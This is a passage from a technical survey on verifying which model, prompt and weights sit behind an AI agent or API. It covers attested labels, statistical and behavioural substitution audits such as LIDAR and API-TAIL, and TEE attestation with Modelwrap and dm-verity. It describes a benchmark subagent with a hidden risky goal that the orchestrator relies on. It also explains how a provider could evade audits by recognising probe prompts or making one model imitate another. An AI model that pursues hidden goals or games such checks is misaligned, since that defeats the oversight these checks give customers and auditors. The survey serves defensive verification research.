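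The check also runs in the same process as the agent, and its result is unsigned. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and point out that a signature would add nothing when no separate party produces the measurement. As with DIB-Bench, the 100% result shows that the comparison works when the reported value is true, but an attacker who controlled the process could report the approved name.

They have also released a software package that comes closer to a real deployment. It lets an organisation's certificate authority write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into an agent's identity token. The agent's host then attaches to each request a signed report of what is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. The host writes the report, so a compromised host can sign a false one. The attack results come from the simulation, not from this package.

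*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after a name has been checked. In its benchmark, an orchestrator agent hands work to four subagents and sees a label for each, such as its model or model family. One subagent has a private, risky goal. Researchers can change a label without changing the model behind it.

The labels seem to matter a great deal. With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks, and with reversed labels in 74.6%. (In the paper's worked examples, the available subagents change along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.)

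One of the defences they tried was to attest the labels. The software holds a trusted list of the provider and model name for each subagent. It rejects the whole group if a configured name differs from the list, and checks the names again on every request to a model. The orchestrator then sees labels that it can rely on. One might expect this to help, but the average harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, went up in all three agent runtimes:

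| Agent runtime | No defence | Attested labels | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Mao and colleagues suggest that attestation made the labels more credible, so the orchestrator trusted the risky subagent more. The evidence for this is thin because they tested the defences with only one orchestrator model, the OpenClaw difference is tiny, and hiding the labels also raised harm slightly in two of the runtimes. On other measures, attestation sometimes helped.

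Regardless of those numbers, the experiment's design shows that a subagent could be dangerous even if every attested label were true. The danger came from the subagent's private goal, which was in its system context, but the defence read only the provider and model names. A tool server that received a verified model name along with an SVID would similarly be unable to tell from them whether an agent had a harmful goal.

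The checks differ in what they read and in who reports it:

| Check | Model | System prompt | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, benchmark | Hash of a record describing it | Hash | The researchers' own software |
| Nguyen and Husain, simulation | Apparently a name or setting | Hash | The agent's own process, unsigned |
| Nguyen and Husain, package | Whatever the host reports | Hash | The agent's host, signed |
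| Mao and colleagues, attestation | Provider and model names | Not read | Software beside the orchestrator |

None of them used a hash of the weights signed by hardware that the operator cannot alter.

### Does the agent behave the same after a swap?

Few people would care which model an agent used if it behaved identically on all of them. Developers often assume that an agent will behave almost the same when they upgrade its model and keep its instructions and memory files.

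Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They wrote a persona file describing an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and a memory file recording three occasions when the assistant resisted pressure to cut corners. They gave both files to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice scenarios from 12 regulated fields, each followed by a message that challenged its decision. They ran each scenario five times under each of four conditions: with no files, with the files, with the same files in a new session, and with the files plus an instruction to stay true to them, for a total of 5,760 runs.

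After the challenge, Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Swapping GLM for Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and swapping Gemma for DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). Reloading the same model in a new session changed the rate by less than one point, and the difference between GLM and DeepSeek was similarly small, at 0.7 points.

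Kang and colleagues go too far when they describe the swap between GLM and DeepSeek as preserving the agent's identity. The interval for this pair runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the difference could be as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. The two models could also have broken the rules in different scenarios and ended up with similar totals. The 2.5-point result is weak evidence of a difference, because its interval only just excludes zero and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

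Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so these statements did not help tell the models apart. The shared files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

These differences are small, on a test where every model did well, and measuring them took 480 runs per model. An operator who sampled a few dozen tool calls would probably miss them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) found much larger effects when the task depended on memory. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each condense 48 invented histories into notes, then answer questions from their own notes and from the other model's.

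Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.28 points when it used Llama's notes instead of its own. Llama's accuracy rose by 9.91 points when it used Qwen's notes, because Qwen had left out less of the evidence. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead of free notes, accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 points.

Swapping the model in either direction would change its entry in the manifest but leave the memory file's hash the same. The comparison would show the same mismatch for the swap that lost 13 points and the one that gained 10.

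## Controlled experiments on recognising a model by its behaviour

A shop that rents a model from Acme cannot hash the model's weights, but it can send questions to Acme's service and study the answers. Models have recurring behaviours, such as using certain words and numbers often or testing code before calling it finished. Several research groups have measured how well such behaviours identify a model in experiments where the researchers know which model is answering.

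### Reference, probes and comparison

Most of these tests follow the same procedure. The auditor finds an endpoint they trust to serve the named model, sends it a set of test prompts (probes) and stores the replies as a reference. They then send the same probes to the service under test and calculate how likely a difference as large as the one observed would be if the two endpoints behaved alike. The audit of shadow APIs included a test of this general kind.

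*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test with five probes, each asking for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing at random, and their preferences differ. For example, if the official endpoint picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, a router serving the same model should pick it about 30 times in 50. A count of 15 would be more than four standard deviations below that, so chance would be a poor explanation. The method runs a chi-squared test on each probe and combines the five results into one p-value.

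An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models the team priced. The reference takes another 5,000 requests, but the auditor can reuse it. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of these models. That average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint per model, so the false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

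Miao and colleagues stress that they test an endpoint's behaviour, not its weights, so a failure could again come from a hidden prompt. For a closed model, the trusted reference endpoint is normally the maker's own API, which allows a check on resellers but not on the maker. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a customer who buys directly can only compare the API's replies with its earlier ones. This comparison reveals a change but not which model was there originally.

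### Substitutes that closely resemble the original

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several existing tests on substitutes that ought to be hard to detect. They state the auditor's null hypothesis as

P<sub>actual</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>spec</sub>(y | x) for all prompts x in the intended use,

where the left side is the probability that the service gives reply y and the right side is the same probability for the advertised model.

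One such substitute is a quantised (reduced-precision) copy. The team trained text classifiers to tell each of four open models from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% in telling larger from smaller models of one series.

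Benchmark scores didn't help much either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

Cai and colleagues also ran a model equality test, which compares two sets of replies token by token and checks whether they differ more than randomly shuffled sets would. The test's developers had reported a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across a range of distortions. Cai and colleagues found a power below 20% against 8-bit copies of the smaller models. The test did better on the larger models, but only when the copy answered every request. When the copy answered a fifth of requests, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test could no longer distinguish the copy from the original.

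Exact text comparison could not replace statistical tests, even with the model set always to choose its most likely next word. Over 100 queries, the outputs of the API services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. The probabilities that some APIs return with each word are a stronger signal, but they also vary somewhat with hardware, the auditor needs the model's weights to check them, and a provider can stop supplying them.

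### Substituting only some of the calls

A provider that substitutes every call takes a larger risk than one that substitutes a few. Suppose a provider sends 5% of calls, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. Each independent probe has a 95% chance of missing the substitute, so the chance that at least one of m probes meets it is 1 − 0.95<sup>m</sup>. For this to reach 95%, m has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

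which means 59 probes.

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the substitute whenever it answers a probe. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gives a more general formula. If the provider substitutes a share ε of calls and each substitute reply reveals the substitution with probability q, the chance that m probes produce at least one revealing reply is 1 − (1 − εq)<sup>m</sup>. With q = 0.5, the auditor needs 119 probes instead of 59.

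Replies from an honest provider can also look suspicious. If 1% of them do, an auditor who sends 59 probes and reacts to any suspicious reply will accuse an honest provider 45% of the time. Keeping false accusations to 5% would require fewer than about one honest reply in 1,000 to look suspicious. Practical tests therefore usually require more than one suspicious reply before an accusation, which takes more probes.

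The number of extra probes needed depends on how the two models' replies differ. If the substitute often produces replies that the named model almost never would, the number of probes grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the share of calls substituted, so halving ε doubles the number. If the two models give the same replies with slightly different frequencies, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Su and colleagues' proven limit on the advantage, at most Nε, also applies here, because substituting few calls keeps the average output shift small.

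Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked 17 models for random strings of digits and tested whether the answers revealed traffic mixed from two models. For the median pair of models, the number of queries needed to separate honest from mixed traffic halved each time the second model's share doubled, from about 64 at a 5% share to 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These figures are based on how well the test ranks services, not on a fixed false-alarm rate. Their practical audit excluded 54 of the 272 pairs as too hard to separate. On the remaining pairs, it used 80 queries and detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms.

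If all 59 of the shop's probes get correct replies, the shop can be fairly confident that Acme substitutes another model in less than 5% of calls, provided that Acme treats probes like other traffic. But if the shop makes 2,000 refunds a month, a share just under 5% would still mean that the substitute proposed almost 100 of them, and the shop couldn't tell from the probes which ones. A failed audit wouldn't identify them either. At a 5% share, the right model would have proposed about 1,900 of the 2,000 refunds.

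The probes are evidence about the service during the audit. The refund on order 8812 came from a different request at a different time, so the shop cannot certify that call by sending more probes.

### Honest providers with different settings

In the experiments so far, the honest provider behaved exactly like the reference. Real providers choose their own sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are), penalise repeated words, or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution that tolerates such choices.

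The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and runs them locally to score each reply. At every position t in the reply, the model gives the actual token some probability. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, s<sub>t</sub>. The model's predictions also determine the surprisal to expect there, H<sub>t</sub>, and its variance, σ<sub>t</sub>². The score for the whole reply is

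z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²),

so a reply scores high if the claimed model finds it much more surprising than its own typical output.

An honest provider with unusual settings tends to shift all the scores together, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few replies that stay surprising. The auditor looks for a single temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for that count, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count's 95th percentile for each, and uses the highest.

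Mei and colleagues checked for false alarms on 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. To simulate dishonest endpoints, they mixed replies from a substitute model's API with locally generated replies from the claimed model. The table shows how often the test detected the main substitute when that model answered 10% of requests.

| Claimed model and reply length | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate (200 requests) |
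|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 19% | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 41% | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 56% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 98% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. On the short replies, a model equality test calibrated on the same configurations never detected the 10% substitution.

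The main Qwen substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, bought from an independent provider. When the team bought the same release from its developer's platform, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits with long replies, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. The way a model is served can evidently affect this test's result as much as which model it is.

The false-alarm rates also depend on which configurations are listed. When Mei and colleagues left out configurations with penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although nothing indicated that it was serving another model.

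The test cannot judge a single reply, because an honest provider can return some surprising ones and still pass. On short Qwen replies, the threshold allowed seven in 200.

### LIDAR: three pairs of coding tasks

All these tests use a model's text. Inside an agent, the runtime's instructions and tool results also shape that text, so a fingerprint made from plain questions and answers may no longer match the model. The agent's actions may also be recognisable. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built LIDAR to identify the model behind a coding agent from the agent's actions.

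The auditor runs the agent runtime, the tools and a small code repository on their own machine. Only the model is remote, as in the refund agent's deployment C. The agent then works through three pairs of tasks, each with a normal version and one with a controlled change:

| Pair | Task | Controlled change |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that handles blank text wrongly | The prompt also tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
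| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, confirm that the tests pass | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Resolve | Make usernames lowercase and trim the spaces, without editing the tests | One test wrongly requires the original capitals |

Agents can reach the same fix in different ways. On the normal verify task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing, and MiniMax M3 looked up where else the code was used and ran the tests.

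The six runs, each in a new session, make one sample, which LIDAR turns into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe individual runs, for example whether the agent ran a check after its last edit or retried a failed test without looking into the cause. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations that summarise behaviour across the six runs, such as the order of reading, editing and testing. Wang and colleagues left out response times, file paths and model names.

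They collected 15 reference samples for each model. To identify a new sample, LIDAR measures its distance d<sub>i</sub> from each of a model's n references, after moving the references part of the way towards their average. The distance allows for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. The model's score is

log[(1/n) Σ exp(−d<sub>i</sub>² / 2t)],

where t sets how quickly a reference loses influence with distance. The model with the highest score is the best match.

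### How often LIDAR was right

The team tested 24 models from eight families (GPT, Claude, Qwen, GLM, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax) in three agent runtimes. In the closed-set test, the right answer was always one of the 24, so random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.

In the open-set test, LIDAR could also answer "unknown". The test used 16 models as the registered set, four others to tune a detector for unfamiliar models, and the remaining four for the final evaluation only.

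| Runtime | Closed set: correct | Open set: registered model correctly accepted | Open set: unregistered model wrongly accepted | Open set: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of registered models it correctly accepts and the share of unregistered ones it rejects.

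The closed-set results were 14 to 30 percentage points above the best of three older methods. The open-set results are a better guide to a real audit, because a dishonest provider may use a substitute that isn't on the auditor's list. In those tests, LIDAR failed to confirm the right model in 24% to 29% of samples, so a single "unknown" result is not enough to accuse a provider. One stricter calibration reduced the rate of wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but it also reduced the rate of correct acceptances to 58.8%.

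The four final unknown models all came from families already in the reference set. This makes the test harder in one respect, because models in the same family resemble each other. However, four models are a small sample of the substitutes a provider might use.

### Separate references for each runtime

Wang and colleagues collected references and fitted the identifier separately for each runtime. The runtimes offer different tools, build the context differently and stop under different rules, so the same model may take different steps in each. A reference collected in OpenCode could make an honest service running in OpenHands look dishonest. LIDAR translates each runtime's records into common actions such as inspecting or editing, which makes the records comparable but doesn't remove the runtime's influence on the model.

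The auditor therefore has to know which runtime the agent uses. The team did not test LIDAR on unknown runtimes or on agents that use different models for different steps. If the agent's SPIFFE registration entry pins the runtime's image digest, an outside auditor who can read the entry has some evidence that the runtime is the version they collected references for.

Wang and colleagues call LIDAR's verdicts "behavioral evidence, not remote attestation". In attestation, a component signs a statement about what it has measured. LIDAR never measures the weights, and the remote service signs nothing. A match means that the service behaved more like one model's references than the others', and two different sets of weights could both produce that result.

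### When an honest provider changes the agent's settings

LIDAR's references come from one configuration of each model, and a provider can change that configuration without changing the model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this undermines most existing tests of coding-agent services. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, such as with reasoning on or off or with an added system prompt. When reasoning was off, three existing methods, including the model equality test and the random-string test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, rejected the honest service in every audit.

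Lu and colleagues' coding tasks cover the same three themes as LIDAR's: verification, recovery and conflicting requirements. Using evidence from these tasks and some additional probes, they falsely accused the honest Qwen service in 68.6% of audits when they compared it with only its default configuration, but in 1.4% when they compared it with all nine configurations. This is a good reason to doubt LIDAR's verdict on a provider whose settings are unknown, although it doesn't directly measure LIDAR's error rate.

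Across six settings with open-weight models, collecting more data raised the average false-accusation rate from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. A larger sample makes a test better at detecting any difference, including a permitted one. Tolerating larger differences does not solve this, because some permitted changes changed the agent's behaviour more than real modifications of the weights did.

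Their solution is to list the permitted configurations in advance, collect references for each, and reject the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. Across 18 combinations of claimed model, runtime and task set, the false-accusation rate was never significantly above 5%. The method detected most substitutes, but it often missed blends of the model Devstral with a small proportion of its predecessor.

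The list also has to specify what counts as the same model. Lu and colleagues permitted the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B but treated the official 4-bit version as a substitute. A customer and a provider could easily disagree about this, so they would need to settle it before the audit.

### Providers that expect an audit

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could also evade these tests by recognising likely audit prompts, for instance by matching them against known benchmarks, and sending only those to the advertised model. Every probe then gets a genuine reply while ordinary customers get the substitute. The 59-probe calculation does not hold here, because it assumes that the provider chooses at random which calls to substitute. Probes that look like normal work are harder to recognise, but LIDAR's six tasks are fixed and public, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether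 a provider could recognise them.

The LIDAR experiments tested two simpler kinds of interference on six models. Instructing the model to hide its identity lowered LIDAR's accuracy from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent and had no effect in OpenCode. Rewriting the final answer had no effect in either, since most of the evidence is in the model's actions. Deliberate imitation is a more serious threat. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

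### What a tool server could recognise

LIDAR's auditor gives the agent its tasks and sees every step, whereas a tool server usually sees only the requests that reach it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a website could still distinguish 14 models from what their browser agents did on its pages, scoring up to 96% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. Like LIDAR, this method needs labelled examples for each combination of model and runtime.

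*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) examines how a server could identify which model is attacking it. The study's decoy services require the agent to write something, such as a change record, before they release what the agent is looking for. Sometimes the agent also has to name its model. The researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the stated name where it was valid and the writing style otherwise. When they told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

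An ordinary tool server could collect similar text, for example by requiring a written reason for each refund. With only a sentence or two, its accuracy in identifying the model would probably be below 90%, and the right model might not be among its references. Even at 90% accuracy, a server that rejected every apparent mismatch would reject about one honest agent in ten.

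## Hardware evidence: measuring the weights a server loads

Behavioural tests rely on many replies, and the shop cannot use them to identify which weights produced the proposed refund on order 8812. If an inference server runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor can provide more direct evidence by signing a report of the software that started there, but by default the report does not cover the weights.

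### Remote attestation

Most TEEs for AI inference are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a larger host, and the host's operator can normally read its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator never receives. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such a machine is running. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, divide the work among an attester, which supplies evidence, a verifier, which checks it, and a relying party, which decides whether to trust the attester. In deployment B, the inference server would be the attester and the agent runtime the relying party, perhaps with a software library as the verifier. A typical exchange goes like this:

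1. The host starts the virtual machine. The processor records hashes of the firmware, the kernel and the kernel command line (settings that the kernel receives at startup). These hashes form the launch measurement.
2. Software inside the machine generates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The runtime sends a nonce that it has never used before.
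4. The processor signs a report containing the launch measurement, the nonce and a hash of the connection's public key.
5. The verifier follows the signature up to the chip maker's root certificate.
6. The verifier compares the launch measurement with a reference value for the approved software.
7. The runtime connects and confirms that the server is using the key in the report.

The nonce stops the server from replaying a report made before somebody changed the software. The connection key is meant to stop an operator from showing a report from a machine running the expected software and then answering from a different machine.

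A launch measurement identifies the software on a server only to someone who knows which software produces that measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends reproducible builds for this, among other methods. One party publishes the compiled program, and others build it again from the same source code and check that the results are identical. Tinfoil, a company that sells inference in TEEs, builds its system image this way. An automated workflow publishes the expected measurement of each release in a public, append-only log, so Tinfoil cannot change the software without publishing a new measurement.

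### What a GPU's report covers

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode and sign their own reports. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced how this works on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and it uses this key to sign reports. The verifier first checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It then requests a report, which contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. Finally, it downloads NVIDIA's lists of accepted values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report.

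If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence of a genuine NVIDIA GPU with the expected firmware and settings. The match gives no information about the model, because NVIDIA's lists describe only NVIDIA's own components. Two servers could pass the same check while running different weights.

In Tinfoil's system, the virtual machine checks its GPUs while it boots and does not start if one fails. The launch measurement covers the code for this check, so a client that verifies the processor's report also has evidence that the GPU check took place and doesn't have to check the GPU separately.

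### TPMs and measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that SPIRE can use to identify a machine, also signs measurements. In measured boot, each stage of the startup process hashes the next stage before running it. The TPM adds each hash h to a platform configuration register (PCR) by the rule

PCR<sub>new</sub> = H(PCR<sub>old</sub> ∥ h),

where H is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order.

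A TPM does not encrypt the machine's main memory. An operator with root access could alter the inference server once it was running, and the TPM would still sign the original values. A TEE, by contrast, is meant to keep the operator out for as long as the machine runs. Some products combine the two, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe confidential systems that report their measurements as PCR values.

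### Weights that arrive after launch

The processor takes the launch measurement when the virtual machine starts, before the inference server reads the weights from disk. The attestation report may therefore identify the entire operating system but not the model.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general-purpose loader that receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs them. According to the paper, one program can serve many models. Acme could load its largest model on one server and its smallest on another, and both servers would produce the same launch measurement.

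Acme could close the gap by building the weights into the virtual machine's image, much as the shop does with its container image in deployment A. It would then have to rebuild the whole image for every model. Tinfoil (2026) uses a more flexible method called Modelwrap. The launch measurement covers both a hash of the weights and the code that blocks reads of any data that doesn't match it.

### Modelwrap, a Merkle tree and dm-verity

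Modelwrap downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights. It checks the files against the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image, always in the same layout. Then it computes a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets a computer check one part of a file without reading the rest.

Take a model of 140 GB. Modelwrap divides the image into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), which gives about 34 million blocks, and hashes each one to 32 bytes. A 4 KB block has room for 128 of these hashes. The tool fills such blocks with hashes, hashes those blocks in turn, and continues until one hash remains:

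| What is being hashed | Number of hashes | 4 KB blocks that hold the hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of weights | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| First level of hash blocks | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| Second level | 2,087 | 17 |
| Third level | 17 | 1 |
| Top block | 1 (the root hash) | None |

The hash blocks take up 1.1 GB in total, or about 0.8% of the model's size, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. Changing one bit of the weights changes the hash of its block, one hash at every level above, and the root. To check one block of weights from scratch, the machine needs five hash calculations instead of 34 million.

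The launch measurement then has to cover the root hash. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash goes into a configuration file, and the SHA-256 hash of that file goes on the kernel command line, which the processor measures. As the virtual machine boots, it checks that the configuration file matches that SHA-256 hash.

The Linux kernel checks the weights with dm-verity, which Android phones have long used to detect tampering with their system files. Whenever the inference server reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the hash tree up to the root. If the result differs from the attested root hash, the kernel returns a read error and the server never receives the data. The inference server needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run ordinary vLLM.

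This would stop the engineer in deployment B who copied different weights onto the volume and kept the same SVIDs. The server would get a read error at the first altered block. If the engineer also replaced the root hash in the configuration file, that would change the file's hash and therefore the launch measurement, and the runtime would reject the report.

Anyone can verify a public model by running Modelwrap on the same Hugging Face version and comparing root hashes. Tinfoil took about 13 minutes to prepare a 554 GB image. When nothing was cached in memory, dm-verity's checks made reading the model files from a fast drive take about 80% longer. The delay occurs mainly when the server starts, and dm-verity does not slow the model's replies once the weights are in GPU memory.

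### From a root hash to the name a customer requests

Customers request a model by name, so the service has to link that name to the hash. Tinfoil does this with an API router that runs in its own TEE. The router's compiled code includes a list that maps each model name to a public code repository, so the router's measurement covers the list. The router forwards requests only to servers whose reports match the latest release in that model's repository, and it repeats this check periodically.

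If Tinfoil released a configuration with different weights, the router would start to accept servers that used them, even though the customer would still be requesting the same model name. Each such change would leave a public record. A bank that needs the exact weights it tested should compare the root hash itself rather than rely on the name.

Each reply also has a header that identifies the server behind it. The shop could log this header with the refund, then look up that server's release in the router's published list. The configuration file in the release's public repository contains the root hash. For a single tool call, this is much better evidence than any number of probes, if the router and its hardware are sound. The tool server would still receive only the caller's identity, unless somebody put the result of this lookup into a credential.

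### Signing the model files

A developer can also sign the weight files, and Sigstore has tools for this. The user checks the signature after downloading the files.

Tinfoil objects that an attacker could replace the weights after the server checks their signature but before it loads them. In its threat model, the attacker controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on the host, and can therefore alter the disk. With dm-verity, the check happens on every read, so there is no gap between checking and loading. A server could also copy the files into protected memory, check them there and load that copy, but it would need room for all 140 GB.

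A root hash shows which bytes the server read, but not who made them or what they are called. A signature can supply the developer and the name, so an operator can use both methods together.

### Hidden weights

For a public model, a customer can match the root hash to files that anyone can inspect. The hash proves less for most commercial models because their weights are secret.

Suppose Acme serves its model from a TEE with Modelwrap, and every report leads to a root hash that starts with `8e21`. Tinfoil notes that customers can then verify that they get the same model each time without seeing the weights. The bank could record the full hash while it tests the model and have its runtime refuse any server with a different one, without needing to know what Acme calls the model.

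The hash alone doesn't show that these are the weights of `acme-large-2026-09-14`. A reseller could load a small open model under a secret root hash and sell it under Acme's name, and the reseller's reports would still be consistent from day to day. To rule this out, Acme would have to sign a statement that links `8e21` to the model name. A customer could then compare the reseller's report with Acme's statement.

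A signed link still depends on Acme's honesty. Acme could attach the name to a cheaper model from the start, or sign one hash for reviewers and another for everyone else. A public log of these signed statements would expose the conflicting hashes, as long as customers compared what they received with the log. Detecting a mislabeled model would require an independent party to test the model and publish the root hash with the results.

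A changed root hash shows that the files differ, but not that the model behaves differently, since repacking the same numbers into another file format also changes the hash. More worryingly, an inference server can reduce the weights' precision after reading them, which can change the model's behavior without changing the root hash. A customer can detect this only if the measured configuration or program fixes the precision setting and somebody has read that configuration or program.

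### Encrypted weights and attested servers

Developers of secret models have their own reason to want attestation, since they may have to place valuable weights on another company's machines. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted until the server has proved what software it is running:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key management service.
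2. The server starts in a TEE, copies in the encrypted weights and contacts the service.
3. It sends a signed attestation report that contains a temporary public key.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

This process gives the developer evidence about the server but gives the customer almost no evidence about the model. The paper is mainly about confidentiality, and it describes letting customers verify the workload as beneficial but optional. Even a customer who verified the loader would not know which weights it had received.

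The key service could still help an investigator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the service as a way to detect theft. If Acme used a separate key for every model, the same log would record which models' weights each server had been able to decrypt. An outsider would have to trust Acme or its cloud provider, whichever kept the log.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes similar work with Tinfoil, in which the developer signs the weights and encrypts them inside a container image. The developer verifies the server before releasing the key, and the user verifies that the server runs the approved model and inference code. Red Hat presents this as exploratory work, not as part of a supported product.

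The same arrangement lets an outsider test a model whose weights are secret. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a project between Tinfoil and Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The developer's weights and the auditor's tests go into a TEE running software that both sides have agreed on, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor can also examine activity inside the model, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

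McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. The attestation supports this only if "correct" is defined, for example as matching a root hash that the production servers also report. Otherwise, a developer could submit a well-behaved model for the audit and sell a different one. Developers may not want to publish such a hash because it would reveal whenever the weights changed. The same article notes that developers consider even the size of the weights sensitive.

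### What confidential computing costs

Published costs range from almost nothing to more than half of a server's throughput:

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, short prompts and replies | 35–63% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | GLM-5.1, ordinary inference | 6.7% |
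| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | GLM-5.1, with tools that record its internal activity | 33.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Several models, tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Several models, standard software | 30–40% |

The first row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), and the last two come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Some rows show lost throughput and others show added time, so small differences between them mean little.

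Asad and Grunseid explain the wide range convincingly. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but each instruction from the processor has to pass through an encrypted channel. Sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per generation step, a step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and let the GPU replay it, the ratio fell to 1.04.

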